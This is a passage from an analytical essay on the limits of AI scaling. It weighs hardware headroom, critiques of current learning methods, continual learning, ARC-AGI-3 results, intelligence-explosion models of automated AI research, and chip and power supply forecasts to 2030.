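Faster links could bring a large improvement. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user if its experts communicated over the ordinary network between servers. With Nvidia's GB200 rack, which joins 72 GPUs by fast links, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. They haven't tested this, and the calculation leaves out many real delays. Such a gain would come from new hardware, so it supports neither Fu's claim about existing chips nor Dettmers's claim that hardware has little left to offer.

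Chipmakers can meet at least some of these requests. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support separate scales for small blocks of numbers, which removes some of the extra work that DeepSeek had to do in software.

### 4-bit numbers and newer chips

Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could double peak speed again on chips built for 4-bit arithmetic. Fu sees this as a gain still to come. Dettmers considers it the last gain of this kind, and said in January 2026 that research on smaller number formats was bringing diminishing returns.

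Developers have since moved in this direction. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that DeepSeek released V4 Pro with 4-bit numbers for its experts and 8-bit numbers for attention. This shows that a large model can work with many of its weights in 4 bits, though DeepSeek may not have done the training arithmetic in 4 bits, which is harder because small errors can build up over a long run. On the day of release, the software for AMD's MI355X could not yet run the mixed version, so its users had to use a version entirely in 8 bits.

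Even successful 4-bit training might not double the actual speed. If a chip still ran at 390 trillion operations per second, it would be using only about 10% of its new peak. Developers would save memory and network traffic, but to get the full benefit they would also have to keep the arithmetic units supplied with data.

Fu's point about older chips was reasonable when he made it. Nesov wrote in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* at around the same time that there were too few of Nvidia's newest racks to serve the largest models, so companies that relied on Nvidia were still using older servers with far less memory. Models improved considerably in 2026, as Fu's argument would predict, but better training methods also contributed, and their effect is hard to separate from that of newer chips. It is also normal for models to lag behind new chips. If they always trail the newest chips by a year or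 so, the delay postpones the effects of a hardware slowdown but doesn't prevent them.

### How long the spare capacity would last

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, tripling utilisation would cover about eight months of that growth. If 4-bit training also doubled the real speed, the combined sixfold gain would cover about 13 months. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would cover one year.

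Some people expect much more. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the chip-research firm's founder argues that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. This would be worth nearly three years of growth, but it requires between six and seven doublings that don't interfere with each other. Some of the gain would also come from new chips rather than unused capacity in existing ones. In Patel's own example, DeepSeek shaped its experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on Google's TPUs, so engineers may have to repeat some of this work for each kind of chip.

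Fu argues well against the claim that AI has already reached the limits of its hardware, but less well against the claim that such limits exist. Developers can use the spare capacity in existing chips only once, and doing so would delay the end of rapid scaling by months or perhaps a year or two. That could be enough time to reach AGI if it needs only a few times more computing than today's models, but nobody knows how much it needs. New chips would add spare capacity, since programmers take time to learn to use them well, but only as long as chips keep improving.

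## The view that learning methods are the missing part

Dettmers and Fu disagree about how much more computing developers can get. Several prominent researchers think the answer matters less than either assumes, because today's models learn in the wrong way and more computing won't correct that. Most of them expect larger training runs to keep producing better products, but they doubt that those products will ever amount to AGI.

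People who hold this view repeatedly complain that a model needs far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, and that it stops learning once its developer releases it.

### Four critics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the most sweeping claim. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he calls these models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

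LeCun's technical objection is about prediction, as he explained in a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, covered by The Decoder. A language model chooses the next token from a fixed list, so it can give every candidate a probability. No such list exists for the next second of a video. A model that tries to predict every pixel wastes most of its effort on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A world model instead predicts a simplified, abstract version of what will happen, which a machine could use to plan its actions. LeCun told a conference in July 2026 that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He thinks their fluency misleads people, a point he also made in a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann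 LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, is less dismissive of existing models. He explained his view most fully in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which the Chinese report 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said more data, parameters and computing would still bring progress, but probably not leaps like those of the previous decade, so the field was returning to research. He thinks the basic problem is that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a worse career than a classmate who practises for 100 hours and understands more. He guessed that a system able to learn as people do was 5 to 20 years away.

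In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said AGI was about a decade away. He said agents couldn't remember what people told them, use computers reliably or handle enough kinds of input. Some of this is already out of date. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had worked since. Existing methods produced that improvement, which counts against part of his list but not against his complaint about memory.

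Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, expects a different kind of algorithm to replace language models. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found yet, and that a system built on it would need surprisingly little computing power, so existing chips would be more than sufficient.

### How much data a person needs

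LeCun restated his case on 22 November 2026. An Anthropic mathematician had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, produced with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk had declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, despite billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes some of the replies, including one that pointed out that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training.

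LeCun's own figures support that objection. He estimates that a typical language model learns from about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, reports his comparison with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in about 2 megabytes of visual data per second. That comes to roughly 115 terabytes. At the same rate, a 17-year-old who is about to learn to drive has taken in about 490 terabytes, around eight times as much as the language model.

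LeCun uses the comparison to show that text lacks most of what children learn from. His claim is about the kind of data, not the amount, but the comparison still weakens the contrast between 20 hours and billions. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, since one second of video looks much like the next.

Counting only language, models learn from far more data than people do. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. The model also learned far more facts than any 13-year-old knows, but people become fluent without trillions of words.

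A developer can tolerate very inefficient learning where data is plentiful, because it pays for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as it has chips for. It can also create its own data in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check millions of attempts. The striking results of 2026 in mathematics are what one would expect from such training, so they don't show that models learn efficiently.

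Inefficient learning is a bigger problem when examples are scarce, as in a new branch of science or one company's unwritten practices. If an employee needs five corrections to learn a task and a model needs five hundred, no manager will keep correcting the model. Driving is an intermediate case. Companies have collected huge amounts of driving data, and their driverless cars carry paying passengers in some cities, but in October 2025 Karpathy described these services as small and still dependent on remote human staff.

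### Learning after release

Continual learning means learning from use after release, without a new training run. Today's released models generally don't do this, because their weights stay fixed. Instead, they have a context window, which holds a limited amount of text from the current conversation. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) explains how the permanent weights differ from this temporary window. Developers extend the window by letting a model save notes in files and reread them later.

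Notes work well for facts and instructions but less well for skills, since a person can't learn to play the violin by reading a diary of someone else's lessons. They also take up memory. An AI worker that reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day would accumulate 25 million tokens in 250 days. Keeping them all in its context window would take about 1.75 terabytes with DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its attention memory, and almost 13 terabytes with Llama 3.1 405B. A server with eight MI300X chips has only 1.5 terabytes of HBM. The worker therefore has to summarise, and it may discard a detail that turns out to matter months later.

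Byrnes has since argued that a model trained to imitate people can't become a continual learner just by imitating people who learn. A year of studying a subject changes a person's brain, and what they write afterwards depends on those changes. A network with fixed weights would have to work out the effect of the same changes from the text in its context window every time it produced a token, in effect running a whole learning algorithm inside its ordinary calculations. Byrnes also believes that adding RL after pre-training can't solve this, but that isn't part of his argument.

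His argument is persuasive about learning that goes on for years and produces ideas found nowhere in the training data. It is less clear that most jobs require such learning, because many employees do routine work for which a good manual, a search tool and a record of past cases might be enough.

Developers could also collect what users teach their models and include it in the next training run. Every user would then benefit from everyone else's corrections, and the model would be no more expensive to serve. But many companies would not allow a supplier to train a shared model on their private work, and users would wait weeks or months for the model to learn their corrections.

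### What separate weights would cost

Learning separately for each user would be expensive because efficient serving depends on many users sharing one copy of the model's weights. A server with eight MI300X chips could hold the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B and have about 726 gigabytes left for conversations. A conversation of 10,000 tokens needs about 5 gigabytes, so the server could handle around 140 at once. Each time the chips read the weights from memory, they could use them to produce a token for each of the 140 users.

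If learning had altered every weight for every user, the same server could hold only one person's model. The chips would have to fetch all 810 gigabytes to write each token for that person alone. To serve the next user, the server would have to load another 810 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds over one 50-gigabyte-per-second network card, or 2 seconds over eight. The solid-state drives in Lynn's cluster of 9,216 chips would hold about 44,000 people's models, which is not many for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

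Learning requires a backward pass as well as a forward one, so learning once from everything a model reads would take three times as much arithmetic as only reading it. A common training setup keeps around 16 bytes per weight for gradients and other working data, or 6.5 terabytes for this model. That data would fill the memory of 34 MI300X chips while a single user's copy was learning.

Engineers can avoid most of this expense by training only a small set of weights. The best-known technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction. If one layer contains a grid of 10,000 × 10,000 weights, a full correction would have 100 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two thin grids, 10,000 × 16 and 16 × 10,000, which together have 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many. Each user could have a private correction, or adapter, while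 everyone shares the original weights.

The table compares the options for Llama 3.1 405B, assuming that every adapter is 0.3% of the model's size.

| | Everyone shares the weights | Shared weights plus an adapter for each user | Separate weights for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations on one eight-chip server | about 140 | about 95 | 1 |
| Storage for a million users | 0.8 terabytes | 2.4 petabytes | 810 petabytes |
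| Weights fetched to write one token for each of 100 users | 0.8 terabytes | 1.05 terabytes | 81 terabytes |

Adapters would therefore raise the cost of serving moderately, and existing data centres could handle them. The S-LoRA software, which Sheng, Cao and colleagues presented in 2023, can already serve thousands of adapters from one GPU. Thinking Machines Lab sells a platform for customising models, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. The harder problem is whether such a small change can hold everything a worker learns in a year without damaging the model's existing knowledge.

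### Results so far

When a network learns something new, it often overwrites something old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a small model new facts, then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they adjusted all the weights and by 71% with LoRA. They then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots, where each token uses only a few, and updated only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. This model learned the facts equally well, and its score fell by only 11%.

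That is a large improvement, but the experiment involved simple facts, and an 11% loss would be serious if it recurred with every batch of lessons.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study material from a passage, trained it on that material, and rewarded it for material that led to better answers. The model then answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Scoring each set of study material took 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow for a service with many users. The model still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

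In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues had a model update some of its weights while it read a long document, to store the gist there instead of in a growing cache. With three billion weights, the model predicted text as well as an ordinary transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast on documents of 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding a specific detail in a long text, so it might work best alongside notes.

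All these experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier. They suggest that continual learning needn't require a private copy of every weight, but none came close to producing a model that improves at a job for months.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), may be working on something similar, but the evidence is weak and comes from rumours spread by commentators and investors. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said SSI planned to release its first model that month, and an AI commentator repeated an unverified rumour that a smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes reported speculation that SSI's model changes its weights as it reads.

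Even a good learning method would have to cope with frequent model upgrades. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026), the cloud company Vercel found that use of a typical AI model peaks within four weeks of launch and put a model's half-life at about six weeks. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so a customer who switched models would have to train a new adapter from saved records. This weakens the commercial case for personal learning while shared models are improving so quickly. The figures come from software teams that use Vercel's service, and other customers may switch less often.

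### ARC-AGI-3

If existing models can't learn in unfamiliar situations, they should do badly on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of reasoning, released it in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with how many a person takes.

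The best frontier model at first scored 0.50%, which looked like strong evidence for the critics. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games and manages what stays in its context window). OpenAI had designed some of that harness's memory features, so 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with earlier models.

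Astra appears to have done this with fixed weights, which is good evidence against any claim that models of this kind can't work out new rules. The critics would have had trouble predicting such a fast rise. The gap between the two harnesses also suggests that well-managed notes can replace more learning than the critics think, at least for tasks this short.

But the games last hours at most, so they don't test whether players remember what they learned months earlier. The scores also don't account for how much a developer prepared a model. ARC Prize keeps the test games from the public, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar ones. Sutskever suspects that developers often choose RL tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would make their models like the student with 10,000 hours of practice. A better test of his claim would compare how quickly models and people improve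 over several weeks at a job that developers hadn't prepared the models for.

The result is little evidence for or against LeCun's main claim, since the games are much simpler than a kitchen or a busy road. His recent examples concern driving and robots, and he could be right about those even if language models come to match people at most desk work.

### Finding a new method in time

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new method and denies that this puts it far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of another within *x* years is

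**chance = x ÷ (a + x)**

Transformers appeared nine years before he wrote, and from that he calculates a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he calculates a 25% chance within about five years. He expects the wait to be shorter than these figures suggest, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI will help them.

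He also thinks that a new method would spread quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build larger computers, which they now have. Laboratories have little reason to take risks on other ideas while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, they would try the proposals they had already set aside, and after a few months of confusion progress would resume from where it had stopped.

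The formula is a reasonable answer to the claim that AGI must be decades away because it needs a new idea, but it doesn't support a confident forecast of early AGI. It also gives a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than 27 years. The result depends on which breakthrough one counts from. Counting from the neural networks of the 1950s, the chance of another breakthrough takes over 20 years to reach 25%. AGI might also need two or three new ideas instead of one.

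The claim that useful ideas already exist is harder to assess. Byrnes concedes that people seldom overlook a very profitable invention for years, though he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases. If a good replacement for today's methods already existed, some company would have a strong incentive to test it now. Investors are already paying for that search. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 research laboratories founded in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. This makes Alexander's short delay more plausible, since researchers aren't waiting for scaling to fail, but it also means that well-funded people have been looking for some time.

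Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, gave Alexander a different answer in an earlier exchange, writing in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that it probably does. According to Alexander, Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Developers might reach such a combination gradually, by adding parts to existing models. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* makes a similar point against Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to be of little use until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. The commenter thinks developers could combine the new method with language models, which would make it useful earlier and slow the transition.

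Alexander also assumes that computers built for today's models will suit whatever replaces those models. That is probably true if the new method resembles a transformer with adapters. But if every user needs a separate set of weights, companies will have plenty of processing power and far too little memory, and adding memory will take years. The shortage would matter much less if someone found Byrnes's simple algorithm.

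## The view that AI will speed up the making of its successors

Dettmers, Fu and the critics of today's learning methods mostly ask what human engineers and scientists can still achieve. Other researchers expect AI to take over much of that work. If it does, gaps in hardware and methods may close faster than past progress suggests.

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

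His argument assumes a machine that outperforms people at everything, but newer versions of the argument require only AI that can do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. The work suits automation because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

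### Software, chips and factories

AI could improve its successors by several routes, which differ greatly in speed. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time from one improvement to the next the "generation time", and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples that range from seconds to decades.

- **Software** includes training methods, data, code and the harness around a model. An AI system can rewrite its own harness in seconds. A better pre-training method takes months to pay off, because the developer has to train a new model with it.
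- **Chip designs** take longer. AI already helps engineers design chips, but a manufacturer has to produce and test a new design before anyone can run AI on it, and this usually takes years.
- **Factories and power plants** take years to build. New manufacturing methods can take decades, which is Ord's figure for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips. Robots might eventually speed up construction, though Dettmers denies that even a superintelligence would speed up the production of HBM.

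The argument rests on software because a software loop that takes weeks could repeat dozens of times before a new factory opened. Research on hardware has, if anything, been more productive. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, report that from 2006 to 2022 the cost of computing on GPUs halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. They warn that this may be an overestimate, but it is higher than their best guess for software.

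Better software can also make up for a shortage of chips, since a training method that needs a tenth of the computation has the same effect as having ten times as many chips.

### A workforce of millions

Chan and colleagues estimate how much research labour one company could run if AI matched human experts. OpenAI can generate around 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

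The estimate uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the chips that serve its customers. It also assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computation to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Better software would reduce the computation needed, but the feedback loop would start slowly.

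### When progress feeds on itself

A huge workforce would give research a one-off boost, after which progress might or might not keep accelerating. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the initial boost and any later acceleration separately.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the second with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and the doubling after that is faster still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

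Economists write the same idea as a formula, which Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to explain economic growth:

**growth rate of software = c × (research effort)ᵃ × (software level)⁻ᵇ**

Here c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast, and a lower value means they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

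With human researchers, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in step with software, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The formula then becomes

**growth rate of software = c × (software level)ᵃ⁻ᵇ**

and growth speeds up only if a is larger than b, or in other words if a/b exceeds 1. Suppose b is 0.5. If a is 0.6, each doubling of the software level multiplies the growth rate by 2⁰·¹, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If a is 0.4, it takes about 7% more. The table follows these cases for ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, starting from a doubling time of six months. Eth and Davidson give roughly that figure for recent progress. The last row uses the values that Chan and colleagues adopt.

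| a | b | a/b | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 84 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | 60 months | 6 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 45 months | 3 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 24 months | 12 days |

If the ratio is just above 1, nothing will look like an explosion for several years. A sudden explosion requires a to be well above b.

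### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate a/b by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collect several such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. They include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. For AI as a whole, they allow for improvements that these studies miss and guess a ratio between 1 and 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for their experiments, and automated researchers with fixed hardware would not have one.

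Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure research effort by counting published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold of 1, but the intervals for the other two fields start well below it.

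They try a second method, based on OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers since late 2022. They give computing about two-thirds of the weight and staff the rest, and the growth rates of the two then imply a ratio of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold of 1. One adjustment for fixed computing power would divide all their estimates by three, which would put every one below 1.

The data have serious gaps. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as a technique from computer vision that transformers now rely on. OpenAI's staff numbers exclude the academics whose work the company uses. Ho and Whitfill think that including academics would probably raise the ratio, because academic research has grown more slowly. They also warn that the formula was meant for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, and that nobody knows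 whether it holds when research effort grows a thousandfold. On these numbers, the ratio could plausibly be above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill consider experiments the most promising way to learn more, though they doubt that experiments alone will settle the question.

### How fast it might go

Chan and colleagues average the three fields' central estimates, which gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today.

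Nine doublings make software 512 times as efficient. Epoch AI considers a training run 400 times the size of Grok 4's feasible in 2030. If the calculation were right, automated researchers could make up for that difference in about a year and a half without any new chips.

The result depends heavily on its inputs, and two of them look optimistic. One is the doubling time of 4.5 months, which means algorithms improve more than sixfold a year. Epoch AI's central estimate is about threefold, which would lengthen the 17 months to 29.

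The value of a, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although Jones's theory assumes that a is at most 1 and Chan and colleagues themselves expect researchers to duplicate one another's work. If a and b were both half as large, the ratio would stay the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take 32 months. With both changes, it would take about four and a half years. However, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the initial boost from adding millions of researchers.

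### The time each generation takes

Whenever a/b exceeds 1, the formula gives infinite progress by a fixed date. In the table's third row, that date is seven and a half years after the start. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally, but he thinks the error reveals a flaw in treating progress as continuous, since real AI systems improve in steps and each step takes time.

Ord proves that if making each new generation of AI takes some minimum time, progress can't become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. It can still accelerate for a while. Suppose that each generation is 50% better than the last. If a generation takes a year, AI improves 1.5-fold a year, and if automation cuts that to three months, AI improves about fivefold a year. If three months is the minimum, growth stays at about fivefold a year until some other limit slows it down. Ord considers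 it quite plausible that there will be a period of acceleration, then fast but steady growth, and finally a plateau.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. More research effort can speed up the feedback only so far unless developers also shorten the time between an improvement and its use in the next system.

Pre-training is the obvious bottleneck, since a frontier run can take three months or more. By Chan and colleagues' figures, software efficiency would double every two weeks if progress were ten times as fast as it is today. If each run still took three months, a developer would have to make every new model with methods about 100 times as efficient as those used for the last one.

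Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of the gains to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. Developers could also improve a finished model through fine-tuning or a better harness. These are reasonable ways to save time, but a developer would need another gain of that size each time to keep shortening the runs. Nobody knows how short the runs could get, and Chan and colleagues say they lack direct evidence on this.

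### Whether the loop can start

All these calculations start with AI that can do all of AI research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at today's speed, progress could never be more than ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Chan and colleagues answer that rapid automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but in the study they cite for this, AI can improve hardware as well as software. They have no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

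The critics of today's learning methods would expect those tasks to be the important ones. A good researcher spends months on a problem and learns from failed attempts. Byrnes thinks a model with fixed weights can't learn this way. If he is right, the loop can't run without people until someone finds a better method. AI could still help people look for one by writing code and running experiments. Chan and colleagues include entirely new kinds of AI among the advances automated research might produce.

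More efficient software might not supply the missing abilities either. Most of the models measure how efficiently AI can do research, and Ord calls what they describe an "efficiency explosion". Recent progress has relied heavily on tasks that software can grade automatically. Ord suggests that even with unlimited computing power, today's kind of AI might remain weak at tasks that software can't grade.

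### How sure the proponents are

None of these researchers claims that an explosion has happened. Chan and colleagues write that the gains from automation are still too small to set one off, although they think newer systems are getting close. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion "at least decently likely" if AI can do all the research and hardware stays fixed, but add that "we can't be confident either way". All of them expect progress to slow eventually, as software approaches the limits of physics and the available chips.

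However, the argument that AI will help close the gaps doesn't depend on an explosion. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the ratio is only 0.7 and progress slows from the start. If full automation first cuts the doubling time to a month, which they admit is a guess, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself but still brings AGI forward from 24 years away to 21. He chose the numbers as an illustration rather than a forecast, but they show how small the benefit could be. Ord points out that it could also be large, because a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of ordinary progress every year.

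## Whether enough chips, memory and electricity can be supplied

Nobody knows how much of a chip shortage better software will make up for. The supply of hardware is easier to forecast because companies usually announce new factories and power plants years in advance.

The forecast of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run by 2030 comes from an August 2024 Epoch AI study of whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. The study concluded that it probably could, and that developers would run short of electricity first and chips second.

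### The forecast for 2030

Epoch AI projected each supply from the plans of utilities and manufacturers, estimated how much of it one developer could get, and calculated a wide range for the largest training run that amount would allow.

| Supply | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
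| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

They also looked at training data and communication delays, which they thought less likely to stop growth first.

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" estimates the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster required 27 megawatts, including servers and cooling. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but the paper projects that chips will become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic will halve the energy per operation, and runs will last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

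In one forecast, American data centres grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90, of which 60 go to uses other than AI. If the largest AI company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for one training run, that run would have 8 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's estimate of 6 gigawatts has held up fairly well, though partly because two errors cancel out. Developers did move to 8-bit numbers, but the large runs with published figures gained little speed from it. Without that speedup, the run would need about 11 gigawatts. However, the efficiency of leading chips has been improving by 40% a year instead of the 28% Epoch AI assumed, which would lower the figure to about 7 gigawatts.

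In a later paper with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would demand 4–16 gigawatts, but did not model in detail whether that much power could be supplied. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates to models trained with 1,000 times the compute of the largest model when the report was written. A thousand times Grok 4's training compute would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two and a half times the original forecast.

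The original forecast is for a training run 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If training runs grow fourfold a year from mid-2025, developers would reach that size in about 4.3 years, near the end of 2029. Threefold growth a year would be enough to reach it by the end of 2030.

### How fast supply has to grow

Finishing the run in nine months would take 24 million H100-equivalents, roughly 240 times the computing power used to train Grok 4. Frontier runs in 2025 each used only about 2.5% of all installed AI computing, according to Epoch AI, so the world's supply doesn't have to grow 240-fold.

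In 2024 Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get at most about 20% of the world's AI chips. If the developer used all of them for the training run, the world's total would have to grow 30-fold from its 2025 level by the end of 2030, or 1.9-fold a year. But developers now divide their computing about equally among training, experiments and serving users. If only a third of the developer's chips went to the run, the total would have to grow 2.3-fold a year.

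The actual growth rate is about 2.3-fold a year. Supply growth can therefore slow a little and the run will still be possible, if the developer is willing to take chips from its other work. Old chips stay in use, so one bad year would do little harm, but production has to keep growing at about this rate for several years.

### Chip factories and packaging

Most accelerators depend on three supplies, and a shortage of any one delays the finished chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the arithmetic circuits on silicon discs called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then mounts the circuits and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process called advanced packaging.

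Chip packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, or about 120% a year. In 2024 it had forecast growth of 30–100% a year. The shortage eased within about a year, which suggests that other bottlenecks may also be temporary.

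Wafer supply may be harder to expand. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its most advanced wafers. When they needed more wafers, they could outbid phone makers.

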